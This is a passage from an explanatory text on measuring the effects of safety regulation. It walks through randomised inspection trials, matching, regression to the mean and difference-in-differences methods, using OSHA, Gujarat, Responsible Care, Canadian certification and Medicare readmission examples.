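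The two numbers therefore conflict less than they seem to. The lottery results support an effect of being chosen of about 3%, and Johnson and colleagues got nearly the same estimate from several other calculations. The 9% depends on further assumptions about who would have been inspected and when an inspection begins to work, which can't be checked using the lottery. It is also no more certain than the 3.4%, whose confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 6.6%. The difference between "4%, not significant" and "9%, significant" comes mostly from using the same evidence to answer a different question.

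Either figure would justify the inspections from OSHA's point of view. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, and one serious injury costs society about $54,000 in 2018 dollars, according to the appendix. Preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000, and preventing 2.4 is worth about $128,000, although employers also have to pay for the improvements.

Lengthening the follow-up by a year may have helped the estimate reach significance at the conventional 0.05 level, so it matters when the researchers decided to do it. Their plan, posted in July 2015, set a window of three years on either side of the lottery, and they changed it to four in an update in January 2016. They explain that fewer comparison workplaces had crossed over than they expected, so a longer window would give a more precise estimate. That is a sensible reason, and both versions of the plan are public. But the injuries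 had happened years before the plan was written, so readers have to take the researchers' word that they had not already seen the results. The researchers did take some care to keep the results from influencing their choice of statistical model. They hid the real assignments from themselves, generated 500 sets of fake ones at random, and picked the model that most reliably found no effect where there was none.

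Attrition did little harm in this trial. About 15% of the sample had no injury data after the lottery, often because the workplace had closed or OSHA had ended its survey, but that share differed by only 0.2 percentage points between chosen and comparison workplaces.

The outcome measure is a bigger worry, because employers reported these injuries themselves. Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, and the estimated effect grew slightly, from about 3.4% to 3.9%. This is consistent with inspections leading some employers to record more of their injuries, which would hide part of the benefit. The check is imperfect because inspectors issue these citations. It removed 7% of the workplaces chosen by the lottery and 4% of the others, so the remaining groups were not quite the ones the lottery had created.

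### Which workplaces to inspect

A large lottery can also show where inspections prevent the most injuries. Johnson and colleagues trained one machine-learning model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. They fitted the models on a random half of the workplaces and tested them on the other half, so that memorising the accidents in the first half would not make a model look accurate.

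They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the models predicted the largest reduction. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either rule would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, which can put a small plant with a bad record ahead of a huge one with a slightly better record. But if an inspection prevents a similar percentage of injuries everywhere, it prevents more injuries at workplaces that have more of them.

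The researchers also tested whether OSHA could have done this at the time, by training the models on the lists up to 2006 and applying them to the lists from 2007 to 2010. At the workplaces the models would have selected, being chosen in the real lottery prevented between 0.6 and 1 serious injury a year, depending on the version, compared with an average of about 0.2 across all workplaces in the lottery. The estimates for the selected workplaces are rough, but they come from a randomised comparison. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel acknowledge that using a model that nobody can interpret raises concerns about transparency and fairness.

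### Extra inspections in Gujarat

In Gujarat, inspections chosen at random achieved much less. Besides the trial of auditors, Duflo and her co-authors ran a trial with the state's pollution regulator to test whether more frequent inspections would make factories cleaner. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections and the other 479 to a comparison group. Each treated plant was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Treated plants received more than twice as many inspections as plants in the comparison group.

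In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that plants given extra inspections complied only slightly more often with the pollution limits. They attribute this to the extra inspections going to the wrong plants. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year, while a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten visits. The extra inspections, which were assigned at random, found fewer of the extreme polluters, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

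Duflo and colleagues estimated how much the staff's judgement helped by building a mathematical model in which the regulator knows roughly how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the trial's main result because it depends on the model as well as on the lottery. The regulator's information was poor, which fits with the false readings in the audit reports. With better information, the staff could probably have chosen better still.

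In the American lottery, OSHA also chose workplaces to inspect at random, but only from those it had already picked out for their injuries. Those on the list of the worst offenders averaged 12.8 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers (including injuries that led to restricted duties or a transfer), against 2.3 in the whole private sector. The Gujarat lottery covered a broader group of plants, many of them not bad enough to face a serious penalty. This may explain much of the contrast, though the countries, penalties and outcomes also differ.

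The Gujarat trial changed both the number of inspections and who decided where they went. It therefore shows what extra random inspections achieve, but cannot show directly what the regulator's staff would have achieved by choosing the plants for the same number of extra visits. To test this, a researcher could select some regional offices by lottery, give them the budget for more inspections, and let their staff choose the plants. The unit of assignment would then be the office, so a state with a dozen offices would provide only a dozen units to compare.

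## Selection into safety programmes and matched comparisons

In most safety programmes, firms apply or are picked by an official rather than being assigned at random, so the evaluator has to find a fair comparison group afterwards. To do that, she needs to know how the firms entered the programme, because different routes bias the result in different directions.

### How firms end up in a programme

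Firms that volunteer for a safety programme are often safer to begin with, as were the American workplaces that sought OHSAS 18001 certification. A careful owner already does most of what the auditor requires, so she has little to change to get certified. Early signatories of AI safety commitments may differ from late ones in the same way. But volunteers can also be less safe than average, if firms with poor records join because they have a greater need to improve their reputation.

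Regulators usually target dangerous workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, describe how OSHA drew up the target lists for its inspection lottery. It surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on its primary list. In 2008, the threshold was 11 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer, or 9 that led to time off. Even after a very effective inspection, such workplaces would still look dangerous compared with the rest.

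Firms may also join after an unusually bad year, perhaps because an accident frightened the managers. McLeod (2014), in *Evaluating OHS prevention programs*, summarises a study of the US Voluntary Protection Program by Simon and colleagues. Injury rates rose about four years before firms set up their safety management systems, fell steadily until the year of certification, and then stopped improving. An evaluator would find a large improvement by measuring from the peak, but none by measuring from certification. Some of the fall may come from preparing for certification, and some from rates returning to normal after a run of bad luck.

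### Regression to the mean

A workplace's injury rate in any year is partly a lasting feature of the place and partly luck. When officials pick the workplaces with the highest rates, they pick many that had bad luck, and bad luck tends not to repeat. Suppose injury rates have the same average μ and the same spread in two successive years, a correlation of ρ between the years, and a straight-line relationship. A workplace with rate x in the first year then has an expected rate in the second of

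E[X₂ | X₁ = x] = μ + ρ(x − μ).

Among workplaces that were ever on OSHA's target lists, Johnson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between injury rates in successive years. If the average is 8 injuries per 100 workers, a workplace at 18 would therefore fall to about 13.5 a year later without an inspection, because its gap from the average would shrink from 10 to 5.5. If an inspection also prevents 1 injury per 100 workers, the rate falls to 12.5, and a before-and-after comparison would overstate the inspection's effect as 5.5 instead of 1.

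These figures are approximate. The average is for the listed workplaces, not all American ones. Injury rates are skewed, so a straight line fits them only roughly. OSHA inspected some of these workplaces between the two years, so the 0.55 figure might differ somewhat without inspections. Workplaces also got onto the lists by having at least one very bad year, and rates elsewhere may well be steadier.

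The size of the excess in later years depends on why rates persist. If they persist because of a lasting cause such as old machinery, the excess stays near 5.5 points. If the excess shrinks by the same proportion every year, only about 3 points remain after two years. OSHA's lists used injury rates from two years earlier, so much of the fall had probably happened before an inspector arrived.

A comparison group solves the problem if it had the same bad luck, as in OSHA's lottery. But matching firms on a single year's injuries can reintroduce it. Suppose certification has no effect, and certified firms average 4 injuries per 100 workers in the long run while uncertified firms average 6. If a typical certified firm is matched with an uncertified firm that also had a rate of 4 last year, the uncertified firm was probably lucky. With the same correlation of 0.55, its expected rate next year is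 6 + 0.55 × (4 − 6) = 4.9, while the certified firm's stays at 4. Certification would then appear to prevent 0.9 injuries per 100 workers. Matching on the average of several earlier years reduces this error because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

### Matching, step by step

Matching tries to make up for the missing lottery with records. Some invented figures for 200 firms show how it works.

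| | Share of firms that get certified | Injuries per 100 workers, certified firms | Injuries per 100 workers, uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 construction firms | 20% | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 100 office firms | 80% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The certified firms average 2.64 injuries and the uncertified firms 6.0, a gap of −3.36. Most of this gap exists because office firms, which are safer anyway, get certified more often.

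The evaluator first chooses characteristics that affect both joining the programme and injuries, such as industry, size and several years of past injuries. The data must date from before the firm joined. If she matched on the number of safety officers a year after certification, and certification had led firms to hire more of them, she would remove part of the effect she wants to measure.

With many characteristics, hardly any two firms agree on all of them. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies for Causal Effects*, proved that it is enough to match on one number, the probability of joining given the recorded characteristics X:

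e(X) = Pr(Z = 1 | X).

Among firms with the same propensity score, members and non-members have the same mix of recorded characteristics on average. Researchers usually estimate the score with a logistic regression,

log[e(X) / (1 − e(X))] = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …,

but in the example industry is the only characteristic, so the score is simply 0.2 for construction and 0.8 for offices.

Next, she pairs each certified firm with an uncertified firm that has a similar score. There are only 20 uncertified office firms for the 80 certified ones, so she uses each one about four times, which makes the estimate less precise. She then checks balance by comparing the two groups' averages on every characteristic. A common rule of thumb is that the averages should differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations. If any gap is larger, she changes the model for the score and pairs the firms again, preferably before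 looking at any injuries after certification.

Some firms cannot be matched. If every shipyard in the data is certified, the evaluator has no evidence of what an uncertified shipyard would have done, so she has to drop the shipyards from the comparison. Her result then applies only to the remaining firms.

The estimate is the average difference within pairs. Here it is 0.2 × (6.0 − 7.0) + 0.8 × (1.8 − 2.0) = −0.36, about a tenth of the naive gap.

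This is the average effect on the treated only if nothing unrecorded drives both joining and injuries. In symbols,

E[Y(0) | Z = 1, X] = E[Y(0) | Z = 0, X].

Two construction firms of the same size, one certified and one not, must have had the same expected injury rate without the certificate. If the certified firm also has the more careful owner, and no record shows how careful owners are, the estimate is wrong and the balance check will not reveal it. (The matched controls in the California inspection study relied on this assumption less heavily, because the agency had chosen the inspected workplaces at random.)

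A sensitivity test calculates how large the unrecorded difference would have to be to explain the result. In the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's version, the odds of joining may differ between the two firms in a pair by a factor of up to Γ. Suppose the certified firm has fewer injuries in 65 of 100 pairs. If the certificate does nothing and the two firms in each pair are equally likely to join, the chance of 65 or more is about 0.002. If the certificate does nothing but there is an unrecorded difference, the probability that the certified firm is the safer of the two could be as high as Γ / (1 + Γ), which is 60% for Γ = 1.5. The chance of 65 or more then rises to 0.18. So a trait that raised the odds of joining by half, and almost always determined which firm in a pair was safer, could produce this result on its own, though a trait that strong may be unlikely.

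### Matching against experiments

Researchers can test methods that correct for selection by comparing their estimates with the result of a randomised experiment. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used an American programme from the 1970s that gave temporary jobs to disadvantaged people chosen at random. He replaced the randomised comparison group with people from national surveys and applied the statistical corrections of the time. The resulting estimates varied widely, and many were far from the experimental one.

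*Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* (Dehejia and Wahba, 1999) tested propensity scores, which LaLonde had not done, on a subset of the men in his data. In the experiment, the programme raised these men's yearly earnings by about $1,800. Comparing them directly with people in one of the surveys made the programme appear to lower earnings by about $15,000, because the survey covered ordinary workers. Matching brought the estimate close to the experimental figure. But *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (Smith and Todd, 2005) showed that this success depended heavily on which men were in the sample and which characteristics went into the score.

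Imbens and Xu (2024), in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades*, repeated the exercise with current methods. Once they had discarded people without a counterpart in the other group, the methods largely agreed. They then ran a placebo test, estimating the programme's "effect" on earnings in a year before it began, when the true effect must be zero. The comparisons with survey data failed this test. An analyst without the experimental results would therefore have had good reason to distrust the estimate, even though it was about right. Agreement between the methods would not have been a good reason to trust it, because they all rely on the same records.

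Safety researchers can run the same test on injuries from before a firm joined a programme. The Danish workplaces with certified safety management already had a better injury record before certification, so they failed the test unless that advantage came from preparing for the audit.

### Responsible Care

The main trade association of the US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989. Favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in a decade, and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. Every member had to adopt the scheme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste but let each firm decide by how much. Firms assessed their own progress each year, and in the scheme's first decade the association expelled no member for falling short.

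The industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the scheme look excellent. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), instead compared members with non-members, using the emissions that 3,606 plants had reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they predicted for its size and line of business that year, then averaged the scores for each firm.

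The members were larger, better known and dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had more to gain from membership, which could protect them from outside pressure. They add that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully.

To deal with this selection, they first used a regression that held constant each firm's current emissions, size, visibility and type of business. It relies on the same assumption as matching, that no unrecorded difference matters. Members improved more slowly, by 0.045 a year, on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.40. They then gave each firm its own baseline, which removes any unrecorded difference that stays constant over time. The estimate was no longer significant, but it had not shrunk:

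| Members' yearly improvement minus non-members' | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Holding recorded characteristics constant | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Also giving each firm its own baseline | −0.070 | 0.040 |

Because the regression gives each firm its own baseline, only firms that joined or left after 1990 help to estimate the effect of membership, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms. The data therefore became much less informative, but no more favourable to the scheme. King and Lenox conclude that they have no evidence of a benefit and urge caution about claiming harm, which seems right.

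Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for unrecorded differences that change over time as well. They used instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm joins but affect pollution only through joining. The lottery in a trial with missed inspections is also an instrumental variable. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If the chemical company Dow joins because local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey makes joining less costly, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Another instrument was whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

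The study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals nearly four years of that decline.

That figure is far from settled. In the draft, which covered fewer plants, membership did not reduce pollution on average, and only some versions of the calculation showed that it raised air pollution relative to plant size, by 7 to 9%. The instruments also fail if Dow responds to pressure in New Jersey by changing its methods everywhere, because its Louisiana plant then gets cleaner for reasons other than membership. But that error would make the scheme look better than it is, so it can't explain the estimated increase.

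Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. For the same period, an instrumental-variables estimate suggests that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, while propensity-score matching suggests 0.66. Matching would understate the benefit if accident-prone firms joined for protection and the records did not show how accident-prone they were. The larger estimate is valid only if regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents solely by leading firms to join, which is also open to doubt. All these results describe the scheme before 2005, when it began to require independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

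### British Columbia's Certificate of Recognition

WorkSafeBC, the workers' compensation agency in British Columbia, Canada, pays firms directly through its Certificate of Recognition programme. A firm that sets up a safety management system and passes an audit can get back 10% of its base premium. Firms with 20 or more employees need an outside auditor in the first year, but smaller firms may audit themselves. The programme began as a pilot in construction in 2003 and opened to all industries in 2006.

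An early evaluation compared 5,106 certified firms with 205,000 others. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (2016), certified firms had 12 to 17% lower rates of serious injuries that led to time off, after adjustment for the difference between the groups before certification. Christopher McLeod, who led the work, said that the audit was good at identifying safer firms but that the study's design could not show whether the audit made them safer.

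McLeod added matching in his next study, *The effectiveness of COR in preventing work injury* (2019). He matched 5,224 of 5,653 certified firms to 4,334 uncertified ones and compared how injury rates changed in the two groups. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that lost-time injuries fell 12 to 14% more in certified firms in British Columbia and Alberta, and that matching hardly changed the results.

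That agreement offers limited reassurance, because the team matched on firm size, industry and the premium rate, and its regressions already adjusted for much the same things. Neither method could account for how much a firm's managers cared about safety. Matching also excluded 429 certified firms, 301 of them in primary resources, the sector that presumably includes forestry, where McLeod found some of the largest effects.

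The most precise figures come from Alberta, where McLeod and Macpherson (2024) matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 others in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification*. Lost-time injuries fell 14% more in the certified firms (95% confidence interval 12% to 17%), but disabling injuries fell only 3% more (0% to 6%). Alberta also counts an injury as disabling if the worker stays on the job with lighter duties. Certified firms may therefore have prevented few injuries and instead found light work for injured people who would otherwise have stayed at home, which helps the worker and lowers the firm's premium without making the workplace safer.

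The evidence from British Columbia is somewhat more encouraging. ConstructConnect, a trade publication, reports an 11% greater fall in serious injuries there, which light duties are less likely to explain. Claims that involved only medical treatment did not fall. McLeod attributes this to certified firms controlling serious hazards better than minor ones. Alternatively, some injuries may have moved from the lost-time category into the medical-only one, hiding a real decline in medical-only claims.

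Results for particular kinds of firm are less consistent. The Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, McLeod's research group, found that most of the effect came from small construction firms in Saskatchewan but from large ones in Ontario. Differences between the provinces' programmes may explain this, but with so many subgroups, some differences will arise by chance.

Audit scores seem to be informative about injuries when an outsider carries out the audit. Among construction firms in British Columbia, McLeod found that higher scores were consistently associated with fewer injuries when the auditor was external, but much less consistently when the firm audited itself.

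## Difference-in-differences

Matching can give biased estimates when the firms that join a programme differ from the rest in unrecorded ways, such as how careful their owners are. Difference-in-differences compares changes in injury rates rather than their levels, so it removes the effect of such differences as long as they raise or lower the injury rate by the same amount in every period. The Houston camera study and McLeod's studies of Canadian certification both used it.

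### The basic calculation

Suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 8.0 to 6.0 in firms that come under an incentive, and from 7.0 to 6.2 in firms that do not.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated firms | 8.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Comparison firms | 7.0 | 6.2 | −0.8 |
| Difference | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

The comparison firms improved by 0.8 without an incentive. Assuming the treated firms would have improved by the same amount without one, they would have ended at 7.2 rather than 6.0, so the estimated effect is −1.2. Looking only at the treated firms' change would have given an estimate of −2.0, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would have given −0.2.

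The calculation rests on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the incentive. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the periods before and after,

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | Z = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | Z = 0].

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, point out that this allows for selection bias as long as the bias is the same in both periods. Here the treated firms start with 1.0 more injuries per 100 workers than the comparison firms, and the estimate assumes that without the incentive they would also have ended with 1.0 more. The assumption fails for firms that join after an unusually bad year, because their rates would have fallen anyway.

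Researchers usually get the same number from a regression,

Y_it = α_i + φ_t + βD_it + ε_it,

where Y_it is the injury rate of firm i in period t. The firm effect α_i absorbs everything about a firm that stays constant, the period effect φ_t absorbs whatever happens to all firms at once, and D_it is 1 when firm i is under the incentive and 0 otherwise. With two periods and complete records, β is exactly −1.2. The regression also handles many periods and gives a standard error. Two units are enough to calculate β, but Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, warn that each unit has ups and downs of its own, which can easily mislead a comparison of only two.

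The estimate can also depend on whether the evaluator measures changes in injury rates in absolute or percentage terms. The choice matters more when the groups start further apart, so it matters a great deal when a regulator targets dangerous workplaces, as OSHA does. Suppose that serious injuries at its listed workplaces fall from 12.8 per 100 full-time workers to 11.0, while the rate in the whole private sector falls by a fifth, from 2.3 to 1.84. If both rates would have fallen by the same amount without the programme, the listed workplaces would have reached 12.34, and the programme prevented 1.34 injuries per 100 workers. If both would have fallen by the same percentage, the listed workplaces would have reached 10.24, and the programme caused 0.76 injuries per 100 workers. Two periods of data cannot show which assumption is right.

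Matching firms on last year's injuries would make their starting levels more similar, but it would also reintroduce regression to the mean. Comparing firms within the same industry and size class is safer, because the parallel-trends assumption then only has to hold among similar firms.

### What earlier periods can show

Nobody can observe whether the trends would have stayed parallel, but evaluators can check whether they were parallel before. Suppose that the treated firms' injury rate was already falling by 0.5 more per period than the comparison firms' rate:

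| Periods since the incentive began | −2 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated minus comparison, injuries per 100 workers | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Same, relative to period −1 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.2 |

If that extra decline would have continued, it accounts for 0.5 of the estimated 1.2, and the effect of the incentive is only −0.7.

An event-study plot shows figures like those in the bottom row, with confidence intervals, for every period in the data. They come from a regression that replaces the single β with a separate coefficient for each period before and after the start, except for one reference period, usually the last before the incentive. Coefficients near zero beforehand support the parallel trends assumption. Roth (2024) notes that a plot is more convincing when the line jumps or bends near the start date, because a steady difference in trends could not produce that pattern.

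The plot also shows how an effect develops. Abadie and colleagues use the example of American laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. A regression with a single coefficient estimates the effect at −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people a year, with a standard error of 0.16, so the laws seem to have done little. The plot shows divorces rising by about 0.3 per 1,000 for the first seven years, dropping below the counterfactual by the ninth, and ending about 0.4 below it. The early rise may have come from a backlog of couples who already wanted to part. The effect of a safety rule could follow a similar pattern if firms fix the easy hazards at once and then lose interest.

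### Why a clean past is not proof

Trends can be parallel for years and then separate for reasons unrelated to the incentive. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang in which boys and girls grow at about the same rate until they are about 13, when the boys start to grow faster. Someone using difference-in-differences could wrongly conclude that bar mitzvahs make boys taller, because they happen at about the same age.

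The usual test for parallel trends can also miss a real difference. It treats trends as parallel unless the data strongly suggest otherwise, so noisy data tend to pass. Suppose an incentive does nothing, and the evaluator has one period on each side of its start, with equally precise estimates. A steady difference in trends then produces coefficients of the same size before and after. If the test would detect that difference only half the time, the evaluator will also find a "significant" effect half the time, instead of the 5% she expects.

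Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, examined how much bias could come from differences in trends that the usual test often misses. He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three economics journals and had suitable data for 12 of them. For each of the 12, he calculated how steep a straight-line difference in trends would be if the test detected it half the time. In the worst case, such a trend would bias the result by more than the published effect, and the 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24% of the time. Trends of other shapes could cause more or less bias. For instance, if the gap between the groups widens at an increasing rate, it will be hard to see before treatment and large afterwards.

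Keeping only the studies that pass the test can make the bias worse. Suppose again that the treated firms improve by 0.5 more per period and the incentive does nothing, so that the true gaps between the groups are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. By chance, the treated firms have unusually many injuries in the period just before the incentive starts, and the recorded gap is 1.4 instead of 1.0. The gap seems to have fallen by only 0.1 before the incentive, so the study passes. But the gap then falls from 1.4 to 0.5, so the incentive seems to prevent 0.9 injuries instead of the 0.5 that the trend alone would suggest. In Roth's calculations, this selection increased the bias in most of the 12 papers and could double the bias for the first period after treatment.

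One remedy is for the evaluator to decide what size of difference would matter, then assume a difference that large exists until the data rule it out. A small, noisy study then fails the test instead of passing it.

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, instead ask how large the departure from parallel trends would have to be to overturn the result. Let δ be the amount by which the groups' trends differ from one period to the next. One version of their method assumes that

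|δ after| ≤ M × (largest |δ| before),

where the evaluator chooses M. In the example, the largest earlier departure is 0.5 and the estimate is −1.2. With M = 1, the true effect lies between −1.7 and −0.7. With M = 2, it lies between −2.2 and −0.2. Only when M exceeds 2.4 could the true effect be zero. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals are wider than these ranges because they also allow for sampling error, including the error in measuring the earlier departures.

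Another version assumes that the earlier trend continues roughly in a straight line. If the difference in trends can change by no more than 0.3, the effect is −0.7 give or take 0.3. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) proposes a stricter method, which uses past departures to limit later ones only if the past ones were small enough, and otherwise sets no limit.

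These bounds show readers what they must assume to accept a result. They are reliable only to the extent that past departures from parallel trends predict later ones. A new reporting rule that takes effect in the same month as the incentive may cause a much larger departure than any seen in earlier years.

### Anticipation

Difference-in-differences also assumes that the incentive has no effect before it starts. But firms often hear about a penalty years in advance. If they fix their machines early, the "before" figure already contains some of the benefit, and the estimate is too small.

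Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, penalises hospitals when too many patients return soon after treatment. According to *Comparison of Hospital Readmission After Total Hip and Total Knee Arthroplasty*, the penalty extended to hip and knee replacements in 2014, but hospitals had known about the plan since September 2012. Hospitals may already have been preparing in 2013, so an evaluator who used that year as the untreated baseline could miss part of the effect. The baseline should come from before hospitals knew of the plan, although a longer gap between baseline and penalty gives unrelated changes more time to build up.

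Anticipation and a difference in trends can look identical. In the example with gaps of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2, the early decline of 0.5 may be a trend that would have continued, in which case the effect is −0.7. It may instead have occurred because the treated firms were preparing for the incentive, in which case the right baseline is 1.5 and the effect is −0.2 − 1.5 = −1.7. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows that data from before treatment cannot separate the two, and proposes bounds that allow for both. Knowing the history of a rule helps, because firms cannot have prepared for it before anyone had proposed it. The Danish workplaces that were already safer two years before certification pose the same problem.

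### When firms join at different times

Many incentives spread gradually, as one state after another passes a law or one firm after another gets certified. Researchers long analysed such cases with the same regression as before, setting D_it to 1 from the date each firm joins. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time.

Suppose every firm would have stayed at 8 injuries per 100 workers without the incentive. Half the firms adopt it in period 2 and the other half in period 3. The incentive prevents 1 injury per 100 workers in a firm's first period of using it and 3 in its second.

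| Injuries per 100 workers | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Late adopters | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Between periods 1 and 2, the early adopters improve by 1 while the late adopters stay put, which gives the correct effect of −1. Between periods 2 and 3, the late adopters improve by 1. But if the early adopters serve as their comparison group, the estimate is

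(7 − 8) − (5 − 7) = −1 + 2 = +1,

and the incentive appears to cause an injury. The early adopters are a bad comparison group because they are still responding to the incentive themselves.

The regression mixes both comparisons. In this example it gives them equal weight, so β = 0, although every firm benefited and the average effect was −1.67. The regression predicts each firm's treatment from the firm's average and the period's average, and it gives negative weight to treated firms whose prediction exceeds 1. Early adopters are treated in two periods out of three, everyone is treated in period 3, and the overall average is a half, so their prediction for period 3 is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. As a result, their large benefit of 3 injuries counts against the incentive:

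β = 1 × (−1) − 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

β would have been +0.5 if the benefit had grown to 4 injuries, and −1, the correct value, if the benefit had stayed at 1 for everyone.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, solved this by using only firms that are not yet under the incentive as comparisons. For firms that join in period g, the effect in period t is

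ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | joined in g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | not yet joined by t].

In the example, this gives −1 for the early adopters in period 2. No untreated firms remain by period 3, so the later effects cannot be estimated. If the data also contain firms that never join and stay at 8, the method gives −3 for the early adopters in period 3 and −1 for the late ones. The evaluator then decides how to average these estimates. She could, for example, report one figure for a firm's first period under the incentive and another for its second.

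Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess developed an alternative, which Roth and colleagues also describe. The evaluator estimates the firm and period effects from untreated observations only, uses them to predict what each treated firm would have done without the incentive, and subtracts the prediction from the actual outcome. This method uses all the periods before treatment instead of just the last one, so it is often more precise, but it needs the trends to have been parallel for longer.

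The old regression is seldom as misleading as it is in the example. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) used AI agents to help re-run 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. The estimate changed sign in 14.9% of comparisons with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's and in 12.0% of comparisons with the alternative. Much of that was noise, since the estimate changed sign and the difference was statistically significant in only 3.9% and 2.8% of comparisons, respectively. The newer methods' standard errors were also 40% and 9% larger on average. Abadie and colleagues also think the problem rarely ruins a study.

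Roth and colleagues still recommend the newer methods, because they make clear which firms are being compared. That seems the better default for safety incentives, whose effects may well build up over years and which often end up covering nearly everyone. Reporting the old regression alongside takes little extra work. None of these methods helps if the trends were not parallel, and Hull's comparison does not test whether they were.

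### Medicare's penalty for readmissions

About one in five Medicare hospital admissions used to lead to another within 30 days, according to Ody and Cutler (2019) in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*. Some readmissions are a sign of poor care, such as a failure to explain a patient's drugs before he goes home. Readmissions were costly for Medicare but brought hospitals more revenue. In 2009, Medicare began to publish each hospital's readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, according to the *Mandated report* (2018) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. In 2010, Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which from 2012 cut Medicare payments to hospitals with too many readmissions for these conditions. The penalties exceeded $500 million in 2017, according to *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions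 From the Emergency Department*.

The first results looked very good. Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, compared the three penalised conditions with other conditions:

| Share of patients readmitted within 30 days | 2007 | 2015 | Change in percentage points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised conditions | 21.5% | 17.8% | −3.7 | −17% |
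| Other conditions | 15.3% | 13.1% | −2.2 | −14% |

Zuckerman and colleagues analysed trends over time and found that readmissions fell fastest soon after the law passed, especially for the penalised conditions. The readmission rate fell by 3.7 percentage points for the penalised conditions and 2.2 points for the others, so the simple four-cell calculation gives an effect of −1.5 points. But the penalised conditions started from a much higher rate. If that rate had fallen by the same percentage as the other rate, it would have reached 18.4%, and the estimated effect would be only −0.6 points.

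Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, raise this objection to the earlier studies, whose comparison groups had lower readmission rates to begin with. They also found a problem with the outcome measure. Medicare adjusts readmission rates for how ill a hospital's patients are, which it judges from the diagnoses on their bills. In 2011, it changed its electronic forms so that hospitals could list up to 25 diagnoses instead of about 10. Suppose a hospital readmits 20% of its patients both before and after the change, but the longer lists make them look sicker, so the rate Medicare expects rises from 20% to 22%. The ratio of actual to expected readmissions falls from 1 to 0.91, an apparent improvement of 9% with no change in care.

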